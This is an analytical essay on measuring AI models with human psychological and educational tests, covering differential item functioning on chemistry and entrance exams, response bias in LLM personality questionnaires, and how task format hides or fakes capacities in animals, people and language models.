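The most detailed comparison of abilities is *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, June 2026), which applied DIF analysis to two real exams, with people as one group and chatbots as the other. The goal was to find which kinds of question are unusually easy or hard for chatbots, partly so that schools could design tests that are harder to cheat on.

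The first exam was a chemistry test of 22 multiple-choice questions, which 931 high-school students took to prepare for their final exams. The second was the quantitative part of a university entrance exam, with 40 questions and more than 4,800 test takers. Both included figures and formulas. The researchers tested an older and a newer chatbot from each of three companies: OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-5.2), Google (Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro), and Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet). They attached the exam as a PDF, asked for a list of final answers, and repeated this 20 times per chatbot in separate sessions. This produced 120 answer sheets from what they call "artificial students".

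One study compared how chatbots and people did on each question after matching them on the number of other questions they got right. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions and 29 of the 40 entrance-exam questions. Logistic regression, with a stricter requirement for the size of the effect, flagged 10 questions on each exam.

The two methods seem to give conflicting results about who had the advantage. Here are six of the chemistry questions, with the share of correct answers and the paper's labels.

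| Question | Students | Chatbots | Mantel-Haenszel label | Logistic regression label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Chatbot advantage | Chatbot disadvantage |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | Chatbot advantage | Chatbot disadvantage |
| 22 | 66% | 24% | Chatbot advantage | Chatbot disadvantage |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Chatbot disadvantage | Chatbot advantage |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Chatbot disadvantage | Chatbot advantage |
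| 19 | 37% | 80% | Chatbot disadvantage | Chatbot advantage |

Zeinfeld and colleagues cite question 6 as an example of how matching on ability can reverse a difference in raw scores, but a reversal on this question would be very surprising. On average, the chatbots got 76% of the questions on the whole test right and the students got 71%. Matching therefore compares the chatbots with students who are slightly better than average, which should make the chatbots look even worse on question 6 than the raw scores do.

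The Mantel-Haenszel labels are almost certainly reversed. The chatbots did worse than the students on all eight chemistry questions labeled "chatbot advantage" and better on all nine with the opposite label. Across the two exams, both methods flagged 20 of the same questions. Their labels conflict on all 20, and switching the Mantel-Haenszel labels makes them agree on every one. This mistake is easy to make because an odds ratio of 3 becomes 1/3 when the two groups switch places.

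The mistake does not affect the rest of the study much, but it removes one of the researchers' reasons for checking the two methods further, which was how much the methods disagreed.

In each of 50 placebo trials per exam, the researchers replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people and repeated the analysis. Both groups now came from the same population, so every flag was a false alarm. The Mantel-Haenszel method gave scattered false alarms on both exams, with some questions flagged in four or five of the 50 trials. Logistic regression gave none on the entrance exam. Most of its false alarms on the chemistry test were on questions 5, 9 and 10, each flagged in 8 to 11 trials.

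Scores on those three questions barely correlated with scores on the rest of the test (0.04 to 0.11). More than 90% of students had answered each of them correctly, which leaves little room for a correlation. The researchers therefore recommend using logistic regression and trusting its results only for questions whose correlation with the rest of the test is at least 0.2. This rules out question 5, one of the ten flagged chemistry questions.

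The placebo test could not show how many false alarms come from counting each run as a separate student, because it used 60 different people, while the chatbot group consisted of six models that each took the test 20 times. A stricter version would pick six students at random, copy each one's answers 20 times with a few random changes, and compare these copies with all the other students. The copying would make the six students' particular gaps look like a property of the group.

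Some of the differences are so large and consistent that pooling the chatbots' results doesn't matter much. If each chatbot contributed equally to the 98% success rate on question 17, the worst of the six got it right at least 87% of the time, compared with 48% of students. The chatbots' 48% on question 6 is harder to interpret. Each may have succeeded about half the time, or three may have nearly always succeeded while the other three nearly always failed. The second possibility is realistic because the older and newer chatbots had clearly different total scores. The researchers also checked their method on the older chatbots alone, but the experts worked from the pooled results.

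### What the chemistry experts saw

Two chemistry experts then looked for reasons why some of the flagged questions were easier or harder for the chatbots. They read the questions separately and discussed them until they agreed.

The chatbots had an advantage on questions that require applying formal rules or that tend to mislead students. Question 12 is misleading for anyone who holds the common belief that table salt consists of atoms, when it is a lattice of ions that separate in water. Question 17 asks whether mass changes during a reaction, and students often consider only the original piece of metal instead of the whole system. Question 19 requires following a procedure to work out which substances gain and lose electrons.

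The chatbots were at a disadvantage on questions 6 and 7, which use diagrams of particles in solution. One diagram leaves out the water molecules, a convention that students know from class. The chatbots also did badly on questions 14 and 15, about the volumes of gases. Question 14 gives the volume of one mole of gas, and the reader has to notice that this applies only to the gases in the reaction, not the liquids. In question 15, the words "the volumes were measured under the same conditions" are a hint that volumes can be used in place of amounts.

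The explanation for the diagrams is plausible, because reading a picture is an auxiliary demand in a chemistry test and the chatbots of the time often had trouble with pictures. The experts' suggestion that calculations with many steps are harder for chatbots than for students is less convincing, because question 16 also involves several steps of diluting and mixing solutions, and the chatbots got 92% on it. The experts knew which group each question favoured before they read it. They also read only flagged questions, and might have found diagrams and subtle wording in the others too. A fairer test would have them predict which group each new question will favour before any chatbot answers it.

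Even correct flags show only relative strengths. If a chatbot knows more chemistry than a student but can't read diagrams, the two may get the same total, and the analysis will not show that the chatbot knows more chemistry. The researchers matched the two groups on total score, which was supposed to measure one ability in both, but the flags are a reason to doubt that it did. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the newer chatbots may have seen the questions during training.

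A teacher who wants to know which questions a chatbot can answer for a student needs only the raw success rates. Those rates have to come from current chatbots, because later models may do much better on the diagrams.

*Profiles of Mind* (2026) compares ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek with people on tests of cognitive development, covering language, reasoning and awareness of one's own thinking. It describes the structure of processes in the models and in people as "highly similar". Four models are far too few to estimate how abilities correlate across models. All four also had perfect scores on the language tests, and a score that never varies can't correlate with anything. The same tasks may be easier or harder for both models and people, but that is a different claim from measurement invariance.

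### Questionnaires

Much of the psychometric research on language models concerns personality and attitudes, so its results can't simply be applied to abilities. A personality questionnaire has no right answers, so a respondent's habit of agreeing with everything can determine the score, whereas a habit of choosing the first option on a chemistry test earns few points.

Most of these studies use the Big Five theory, which describes personality with five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. Good questionnaires include items worded in opposite directions, and researchers reverse the scores on half of them. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reports that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

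A model's habit of agreeing with items can look like a personality trait. Suppose model A answers 4 on a five-point scale to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and model B answers 2 to both. A questionnaire that only asks about being talkative will make A look much more extraverted than B. If it includes both items and reverses the second, A scores 4 and 2, B scores 2 and 4, and both average 3. The difference on the first questionnaire came entirely from how readily they agree. The habit also affects factor analysis, because after some items are reversed, those scored in the same direction rise and fall together whatever they are about. Peereboom and colleagues (2025), whose work Lin discusses, found that the factors in models' answers mainly reflected the direction of scoring rather than the traits.

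*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) measures how much of the variation in test results comes from response bias. The researchers gave 56 models questionnaires and behavioural tasks on personality and willingness to take risks, and compared the results with those from large samples of people. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation in the models and 9–16% in the people. The human figure is not negligible, and the paper suggests applying the same analysis to the many human questionnaires whose items are all scored in the same direction.

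Another possible explanation is that the questions make no sense for a machine. Items such as "I like to go to parties" presuppose a body and a social life. *Personality Without Persons?* examined this explanation with 244 models from 49 families. It first assessed whether the items in five questionnaires were suitable for language models, and found that the original human items were not but adapted ones could be. All the models then answered the best questionnaire. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92, so suitable wording was not enough to recover the structure found in people.

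The study also compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and behave well. The further training seemed to move scores towards socially desirable traits. If it does this to every model, it could explain why the models differ so little and why the traits merge. A model trained to seem pleasant will describe itself as agreeable, and also as conscientious, calm and curious.

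*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) covers a much wider range of traits, with 50 models and 45 questionnaires. A single component, meaning one weighted combination of the scores, accounts for 47.1% of the variance. The researchers suspected it reflected whether models attribute an inner life to themselves. Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated how much each of 300 items implied about inner experience. Items with higher ratings tended to relate more strongly to the component, but the correlation was only 0.225. By contrast, the component correlated at 0.910 across models with a score based on a questionnaire about giving socially desirable answers. Both explanations may be partly right, since developers may train a model both to make a good impression and to avoid claiming feelings. Either way, a researcher who used only one of these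 questionnaires, perhaps for anxiety or empathy, could easily mistake this general tendency for the trait the questionnaire is named after.

Personality scores also need to predict behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) took tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for people and compared how models ranked on them with how they ranked on related practical tasks. They concluded that the tests could not be used on language models without adaptation.

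### Whether to abandon human tests for AI

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that interpreting an AI model's score on a human test as evidence of a human trait is a basic error. They compare it to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm and concluding from a reading of zero that the robot is dead.

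A psychological test may not measure the same capacity in a language model as it does in people, for two reasons. First, the test's scoring depends on a statistical model that researchers have fitted to a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. A language model does not belong to that population, so the loadings, which describe how strongly each test item is related to the capacity, may differ. Second, even if the loadings were similar, the construct might not apply, since psychologists developed it to describe creatures with bodies and social lives.

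Sühr and colleagues also object that comparing average scores is a weak test of whether models resemble people. In one human sample, the average Big Five scores were between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. A program that answers 4 to every item on a balanced questionnaire will average 3 on every trait, and so will one that answers 2 to every item, so both will seem to have a normal human personality. This is a good reason to ignore many reports of human-like profiles.

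They do not claim to have shown that models lack personality. In their view, nobody can prove that, and researchers can only check whether the human theory explains models' answers as well as it explains people's. If it does not, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in models, if models have it at all.

Lin argues that a failure to find the human factor structure in language models may mean that researchers used the wrong method, not that the construct is absent. Models may be bad at describing themselves and still have stable tendencies in their behavior. Lin cites a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues, who adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how closely people connect two ideas. The models' results correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of the text they then wrote. The study of 56 models also warns that it is too early to conclude that models have no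 dispositions.

A badly designed test can fail an invariance check even if the capacity exists. But researchers could give this explanation after every failure, so anyone who redesigns a test should say in advance what behaviour its scores will predict, and the prediction should be one that could turn out wrong.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire designed for language models, with 30 runs per item. It produced five interpretable factors, which is better than most human questionnaires have done, but the models' descriptions of themselves did not match their behaviour. Designing a questionnaire for models can therefore give it a clearer factor structure without making self-report a good guide to what models do.

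The two sides are closer than the position paper's title suggests. Lin also wants tests designed for models, and considers direct comparisons of human and model averages uninterpretable without scalar invariance or its equivalent for ordered categories. They mainly disagree about whether the new constructs should stay connected to the human ones. Lin would redefine conscientiousness in a model as something like organising answers well and following instructions carefully. By default, this construct would get a plain name such as "response-organization tendency". Calling it "conscientiousness-analogous" would require an argument that it plays a similar theoretical role to the human trait, and calling it "conscientiousness" would require evidence that the measurements are equivalent. This approach would prevent a good deal of confusion, but it gives up the comparison that makes many of these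 studies interesting, because the redesigned test no longer gives scores on the human scale.

Other studies keep the human test but claim less about what it measures. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares models' answers to a 50-item personality questionnaire with those of 603,322 people. It reports how far each model is from the human average and whether it falls within the range of the middle 95% of people, without assuming that the questionnaire measures the same thing in both. This is a reasonable way to describe answers, but readers who see a score labelled "extraversion" may still assume that it measures the same trait in models as in people.

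The case for abandoning human tests is weaker for tests of ability. Most of the failures above occurred when models were asked to describe themselves, and an exam question at least has a correct answer. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can give useful information about what models can do. They object to concluding that a model that passes an exam has the ability the exam measures in people.

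Whether a test measures the same capacity in a language model as in people depends on what its designers assumed about the test-takers. *How do we evaluate large language models*, from the testing organisation ETS, gives the example of a critical thinking test. Its designers may allow for differences in how well people read, but they will assume that everyone can count and knows which way is north. A language model reads very well but may lack one of those basic skills. A test designed for models could check such skills separately.

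Designers of AI-specific tests would still have to choose which models to test. A human test can stay in use for years because next year's test takers will be much like this year's. But developers replace their models every few months, and a question that separates strong models from weak ones today may be trivial for all models a year later. Test designers will therefore have to keep re-estimating the loadings and intercepts, usually from a small number of closely related models.

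## How a task's format can hide a capacity

Nearly every test makes auxiliary demands, like the guess that hindered the Kpelle farmers who sorted leaves for Sumo and Togba. These demands matter little when all subjects can meet them easily, but a new kind of subject may find them harder than the problem itself.

### A simple model of failure

Suppose a subject passes a trial only if it sees the display properly, understands what to do and uses the capacity correctly. If each of these succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of passing is the product of the three:

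chance of passing = display × instructions × capacity

Here are three invented subjects.

| Subject | Display | Instructions | Capacity | Trials passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 77% |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 27% |
| Third | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 27% |

The first two have the same capacity, but one passes almost three times as often. The third has much less of the capacity but little trouble with the format, and it gets the same score as the second.

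A researcher can tell the second and third subjects apart by changing the task. With new instructions that are clear to everyone, the second subject's score doubles to 54%, while the third's rises by less than two points. The researcher could also add a control task that keeps the display and the old instructions but doesn't require the capacity. The second subject would pass 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the control trials, and dividing its original score of 27% by 30% recovers the 0.9.

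In real subjects, the failures are often not independent. If the second subject understands the task only on trials where it has also seen the display, the two failures overlap and it passes 45% of trials instead of 27%. A demand can also use up part of the capacity, as when an animal has to remember a complicated procedure during a memory test. The 0.9 then falls, and dividing by the control score gives the wrong answer. The model also leaves out lucky guesses. If the first two subjects pick one of two boxes at random whenever something goes wrong, they score 88% and 64%, and the gap looks much smaller.

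Like the unfamiliar tool that halved every child's drawing score, these demands scale the score, so they distort gains as well as averages. Training that raises the capacity from 0.8 to 0.9 adds nearly 9 points to the first subject's score but only 3 to the second's.

### Dogs and the hidden toy

Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, say that every animal in a comparison needs senses that can pick out the apparatus, a body that can work it, and enough motivation to pay attention. Some problems are easy to foresee. For example, most male marmosets are red-green colour-blind and most females are not, so researchers use yellow and blue objects, or black and white ones. A less predictable problem is that a change that removes an obstacle for one species can apparently create one for another. When monkeys have to choose the larger of two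 quantities, baboons and long-tailed macaques do better with inedible tokens than with food, while some studies of brown capuchins have found that they do better with food.

The longest argument of this kind is about dogs and object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. The psychologist Jean Piaget tested this in children in two ways. In a visible displacement, the child watches the experimenter put a toy into one of several boxes, and most children can find it by about 12 months. In an invisible displacement, the experimenter puts the toy into a small container, moves the container into or behind one of the boxes, secretly leaves the toy there, and then shows the child the empty container. The child has to infer that the toy is where the container went, which children manage at 18 to 24 months.

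Dogs hardly ever fail visible displacement tests, in which they watch a toy being hidden. *In what sense are dogs special?* reviews early studies that credited them with also passing the invisible version, in which the toy is moved inside a container. In 2004, Collier-Baker and colleagues reported that dogs found the toy when the container ended up beside the right box and failed when it ended up elsewhere. In *Invisible displacement understanding in domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)*, Fiset and LeBlanc (2006) used four boxes in a row and always left the empty container at one end. Their ten Labradors beat the chance rate of 25% overall, but only because they did so well when the toy was in the box next to the container. When it was in any of the other three boxes, they did no better than chance. Fiset and LeBlanc concluded that dogs follow visual cues and do not work out where the toy has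 been.

But the container may also make the task so hard for dogs, since they have to ignore an interesting object that held the toy a moment ago. Müller and colleagues tested this in 2014 by adding a container to visible displacements, which dogs normally find easy, and the dogs did worse. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, cite the result as a case of a badly designed task hiding a real capacity. They slightly oversimplify the history by leaving out the early studies in which dogs seemed to pass. Müller's result also shows only that the container lowers dogs' scores. In the product model, this means that one of the other factors is below 1, but the capacity itself could still be low.

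Other researchers removed the container from the task. They fixed a box to each end of a beam, let the dog see food go into one of them, and turned the beam. Dogs chose the right box 82% of the time after a quarter turn, but only 34% after a half turn, which is worse than guessing. A half turn puts the empty box where the full one was, so the scene looks unchanged, and young children and great apes have trouble with it too. When the beam stayed still and the owner led the dog halfway round it, the dogs were right 81% of the time. When a screen hid a quarter turn from them, they were right only 53% of the time, so they were probably not smelling the food or reading the experimenter. The groups were small, between 6 and 13 dogs, but the differences were large.

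The beam removed an obstacle, but I think it also changed what the task measured. In Piaget's task, the toy leaves its container out of sight, and the empty container is the clue to where it went. On the beam, the food stays in its box the whole time, so a dog can succeed just by watching that box.

*In what sense are dogs special?* reports that some dogs succeeded even after a delay, which suggests that they remembered the right box, but remembering a box is not the same as inferring a hidden transfer. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* argues that dogs do understand invisible displacement, which it describes as a task in which "the container holding the object is moved". The beam is a fair test under that definition, and dogs pass it, but it leaves out the main step in Piaget's definition, which is inferring the hidden transfer. Jaakkola concludes in a review that only great apes have shown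 they can make that inference.

### Mirrors for elephants, dogs and fish

In the mirror mark test, an experimenter puts a mark on an animal's body where the animal can see it only in a mirror. The animal passes if it uses the mirror to find the mark and tries to touch or remove it. Many researchers treat passing as evidence of self-recognition, and some as evidence of self-awareness. To pass, an animal also has to see the mark, care about it and be able to reach it.

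Asian elephants failed the mirror mark test in a 1989 study by Daniel Povinelli. Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, suspected that the mirror had been too small and too far away. They put one about two and a half metres square inside the enclosure, where three elephants could see their whole bodies and inspect the mirror up close. The test still measured the same capacity, because the elephants, like chimpanzees, had to use the mirror to find a mark on their own bodies. One elephant repeatedly touched the mark on her head with her trunk, but the other two did not touch theirs. Elephants cover themselves in mud and dust, so perhaps paint doesn't bother them, but that is an untested guess.

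Dogs also fail the mark test, and they rely heavily on smell. Alexandra Horowitz (2017), in *Smelling themselves*, therefore gave dogs canisters containing samples of their own odour, some with another scent added. The dogs sniffed longer at their own odour when it had been altered, and novelty alone did not seem to explain this, since they spent less time on the added scent by itself. This changes the task much more than enlarging the mirror does. The mirror test requires an animal to connect what it sees with its own body and then act on its body, whereas a dog at a canister only has to notice that a familiar smell is different, which it might do without recognising the smell as its own. The result is evidence about how dogs treat their own scent, but it does not amount to passing a smell version of the mirror test.

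Cleaner wrasses, small fish that eat parasites off larger fish, are a harder case. The 2019 study *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* used them because they are good at spotting unusual marks on skin and have a reason to respond to them. A wrasse that treated its reflection as another fish to clean would bite the mirror, which would count as a failure. Since wrasses have no hands, the researchers counted how often the fish scraped their throats on rocks or the tank bottom.

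In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, the experimenters inject a brown mark under the skin of the fish's throat at night, then film the fish the next morning for two hours with the mirror covered and two hours with it uncovered. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, found that all 14 of their new fish scraped at a brown mark, and only when the mirror was there. Across these studies, 17 of 18 fish have passed, the highest rate for any species with a large sample. In the 2022 study, blue and green marks, which look less like parasites, did not make the fish scrape.

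The colour result shows that an animal can fail the mark test because the mark means nothing to it, which until then had mostly been an excuse offered after failures. The covered mirror also makes it unlikely that the fish scraped only because the injection itched. Critics are less sure that scraping is the right response to measure. *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, a commentary on the 2019 study, argues that the fish's behaviour counts as mirror-guided self-inspection only on a generous reading. The fish version of the test keeps the main requirement, that the animal connect the reflection with its own body, but the response is harder to interpret. A fish that swims off and rubs against a rock leaves more room for doubt than a chimpanzee that touches a mark while watching its hand in the mirror. Whether passing shows self-awareness is a separate question,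 and it is just as open for species that pass with their hands.

### Autistic people on two intelligence tests

Format can matter just as much among people who speak the same language. Dawson, Soulières and colleagues (2007), in *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence*, gave 38 autistic children both Raven's matrices and a Wechsler intelligence scale. A child can solve Raven's pattern puzzles almost without speaking, while several of the Wechsler subtests consist of spoken questions that the child answers aloud. The autistic children scored on average 30 percentile points higher on Raven's than on the Wechsler, and some scored more than 70 points higher. Non-autistic children in a comparison group had no such gap. Autistic and non-autistic adults differed in a similar way.

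Dawson and colleagues concluded that psychologists had underestimated the intelligence of autistic people. In this interpretation, talking with an examiner is an auxiliary demand that Raven's removes. But the tests also differ in content: Raven's measures reasoning about patterns, while the Wechsler scale adds vocabulary, general knowledge and speed. If autistic children are unusually good at patterns, they will do better on Raven's even if talking with an examiner doesn't lower their Wechsler scores. The comparison group's results can't distinguish between these explanations, because they show only that the tests agree for children whose abilities are more even. A better check would keep the Wechsler questions and change only how the children receive and answer them.

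The size of the gap is also uncertain. Bölte, Dziobek and Poustka (2009) tested 48 autistic people and found a much smaller gap, and only among those with Wechsler IQs below 85. That would fit the idea that the Wechsler format severely lowers some autistic people's scores and hardly affects others'.

### Language models that failed for the wrong reasons

Most of the well-known AI cases involve models from 2022 to 2024, which were far weaker than current ones. These cases are still useful as history because researchers could often change one feature of the format and see what happened.

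One of the simplest examples is arithmetic. Before a language model receives text, a program cuts it into tokens, chunks of characters that the model handles as single units. Some models received long numbers in groups of three digits, counted from the left. For 612345 + 500000 = 1112345, the model had to add 612|345 and 500|000 and produce 111|234|5. No group in that answer is the sum of two groups in the question. With commas in the numbers, the answer becomes 1|112|345, and the last group is 345 + 000. Singh and Strouse (2024) found that commas made GPT models considerably more accurate, and Voudouris and colleagues use the case as the machine counterpart of the dogs' container. The redesign seems fair, since the sum is the same with or without commas. But models still had to add numbers without commas to be useful, so a customer could reasonably care about the lower score.

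Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (2024) compared easier and harder ways of testing the same knowledge in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes Hu and Frank's grammar test. In the harder version, the model reads "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and has to answer 1 or 2 to pick the better sentence. In the easier version, the researchers skip the question and check which sentence the model gives a higher probability. Models often did better on the easier version. Hu and Frank found the same kind of gap in analogies, word prediction and problems with a tempting wrong answer, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data.

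So a harder format can exaggerate the difference between small and large models, as it did for the first two subjects in the table. It can also make a capacity seem to appear suddenly in larger models when those models have instead become better at answering questions about it. Whether answering the question is an auxiliary demand depends on the construct. It is an auxiliary demand if the researcher wants to know whether a model tracks grammar as it processes text, but part of the capacity if the researcher wants to know whether the model can judge grammar when asked.

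Sometimes the people in a study get help that the models do not. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The keys that the man near the doors holds are old", where the verb has to agree with a distant noun. But as Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2023, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. If the models had done worse for lack of practice, people without practice should struggle too, so he also reanalysed the human data. He found that people may have started out no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

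A model can also misunderstand what the researcher wants. In the n-back task, a standard test of working memory, a person sees a series of letters and responds when the current letter matches the one *n* places earlier. Gong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 got worse from 1-back to 3-back, as people do, and suggested that it had a similar memory limit. Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis, in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024), studied a range of openly available models and concluded that poor scores came at least partly from models misunderstanding the task or losing track of it. The answers can help reveal a misunderstanding, because a model that applies the 1-back rule throughout a 2-back test will appear to have a poor memory on the 2-back answer key but score nearly perfectly on the 1-back key. It is also unclear whether the task measures working memory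 in a model, because the earlier letters stay in the model's input, whereas a person has to hold them in mind.

Researchers still disagree about whether the format of some letter analogies hides what language models can do. In these tasks, the solver has to apply a change made in one string of letters to another string. Webb and colleagues (2023) reported that language models matched or beat the average person at them. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) rearranged the alphabet, so that the "next" letter depended on the new order, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in a list, which models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible, and add that people can look back at the rearranged alphabet, which makes the counting easier for them. But Lewis and Mitchell wanted to know whether models could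 apply a familiar relation to unfamiliar material, and finding the next letter in a strange alphabet is arguably part of that ability. Similar disputes arise when models do worse on puzzles shown as images, and when young children fail false-belief tasks told in words.

Since 2025, the most important feature of a task's format has often been how much a model may compute before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf cite Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), who let a model write more intermediate reasoning and got better results on difficult mathematics and science questions. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can repeat its internal processing without writing anything down. One test item describes someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing, the model favoured "jars" as the answer,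 and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks". A model's low score under a tight limit on computation is therefore weak evidence about what it can do under a looser one. But the limit is an obstacle to measuring the capacity only if the construct allows for thinking time. For example, a pupil who needs pen and paper for a sum has shown that he can do arithmetic, but not that he can do mental arithmetic.

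### Species-fair comparisons and anthropocentric bias

Chaz Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that a difference in performance between a person and a machine may come from a difference in competence or from limits on how each can show it, and that researchers should try to equalise those limits before comparing. They can give the machine limits like a person's, give the person limits like the machine's, or design a suitable task for each. Firestone calls such comparisons species-fair. He and Zhenglong Zhou showed people images that image-recognition programs label absurdly and asked them to choose among labels, as the programs must. People often picked the program's label. Some of the apparent difference between people and machines had arisen because people, unlike the programs, could say that an image looked like nothing at all.

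Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply this reasoning unevenly. Critics look for ways a language model could have succeeded without the competence, but tend to accept its failures as evidence that it lacks the competence. Millière and Rathkopf call the second habit auxiliary oversight. They treat it as one form of anthropocentric bias, which is holding models to human standards without a good reason. The other form is dismissing a successful method because people don't use it. They suspect that auxiliary oversight comes partly from a sensible wish to avoid the opposite mistake of reading human qualities into machines.

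They distinguish three reasons a language model might fail a test despite having the capacity it measures: demands in the task, limits on computation, and interference between processes inside the model. The third does not obviously correspond to anything in a test's format. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network developed a general method while it still held memorised answers from training. Those answers kept its scores on new problems down until further training removed them.

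Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the ability to meet a standard "under ideal conditions". For people, there is rough agreement that these are a quiet room, clear instructions and a good night's sleep. No similar list exists for language models, which limits the comparison with people. A researcher who is free to choose the conditions after seeing the results can find competence almost anywhere.

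### What a claimed demand needs

The main objection to explaining failures by format is that someone who believes a subject has a capacity can blame any failure on another demand of the task. They can say that the elephant didn't mind the mark, the dog was watching the experimenter, or the model misread the prompt. If every failure can be excused this way, no result can count against the capacity, and saying that the subject has it predicts nothing.

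Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions that rule out many excuses for failure. A demand is genuine only if it lowers performance, and auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the construct. Experiments can test the first condition. The second depends on how researchers define the construct, and they should settle it before they see the results. The rearranged alphabet may well meet the first condition, and the disagreement is about the second.

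The best evidence that a task's demand causes a failure is independent of that failure. Müller and colleagues added the container to a task that dogs could already do. Researchers can also impose the demand on a different kind of subject. Apes often do worse than dogs at following a human's pointing gesture to find food, but researchers usually test apes behind the bars of a cage. Clark and Leavens (2019), in *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions*, put dogs in a child's playpen to see if a barrier would worsen their performance too. In the first study, which tested the same dogs with and without the barrier, the barrier made no difference to their use of pointing, though dogs behind it more often failed to choose any cup. In the second, which used separate groups, the dogs behind the barrier did no better than chance. The second study gives some support to the idea that the cage lowers apes'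 scores, but the first gives less.

Removing a demand should also help mainly the subjects and tasks that the demand affected. Clearer instructions, for example, should help subjects who misunderstood the old ones and do little for those who understood. If a change raises every subject's score on every task, it may have made the tests easier in general or given the answer away. Worked examples in a prompt can give the answer away by teaching a model the pattern that the test was meant to detect. Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct check is to look inside the model, because a failure is auxiliary if it comes from parts that play no role when the model succeeds. Researchers can do this with few systems so far, and a mechanism they identify may still contribute little to what the model does.

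If subjects still fail after researchers remove a demand, that can also be evidence against the capacity. Fiset and LeBlanc noticed that when the experimenter was in view, dogs often looked up at her and missed part of the container's path. They left those trials out of the analysis, and in half of the sessions they hid her behind a barrier. The dogs still succeeded only when the toy was next to the container. Inattention had been a reasonable explanation for the failures, but this result made it much weaker. Schubiger and colleagues likewise conclude from their review that factors such as mood and motivation cause little error in animal tests once researchers control for them, although test design can have a substantial effect.

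In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) recommend using a battery of tasks for each ability, so that researchers do not miss an ability because one task was badly adapted. This works only if the tasks make different demands, since an animal that ignores mirrors will fail every test that uses one.

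## How a task can be passed without the capacity

A test can also make a subject look more capable than it is. This happens when the subject finds an alternative route, a way to pass the task without using the capacity being tested. The standard example is the horse Clever Hans.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans answered questions about arithmetic, spelling, dates and music by tapping his hoof. Melanie Mitchell (2026), in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, writes that people first suspected a hoax by his trainer, Mr. von Osten. But Hans could also perform when von Osten was absent, and an inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran a long series of controls, which he describes in *Clever Hans*.

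Pfungst's main control was to vary whether the questioner knew the answer. When he showed Hans number cards that nobody else could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated each sum after telling each other their numbers, Hans got 29 right.

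So Hans could not read numbers or add. The test format can't explain his failures, because he saw the same kind of cards and tapped the same way when he succeeded.

Hans answered just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question even silently. The cue therefore had to come while Hans was tapping, and not from questions spoken inwardly, which von Osten believed Hans could hear. To test whether Hans saw the cue, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the tests in which he could still see the questioner and 6% of those in which he could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort does not explain the difference.

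Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. At the right number von Osten jerked his head up a little, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was doing this. Pfungst identified these head movements as the cue, although Mitchell describes it as a facial expression.

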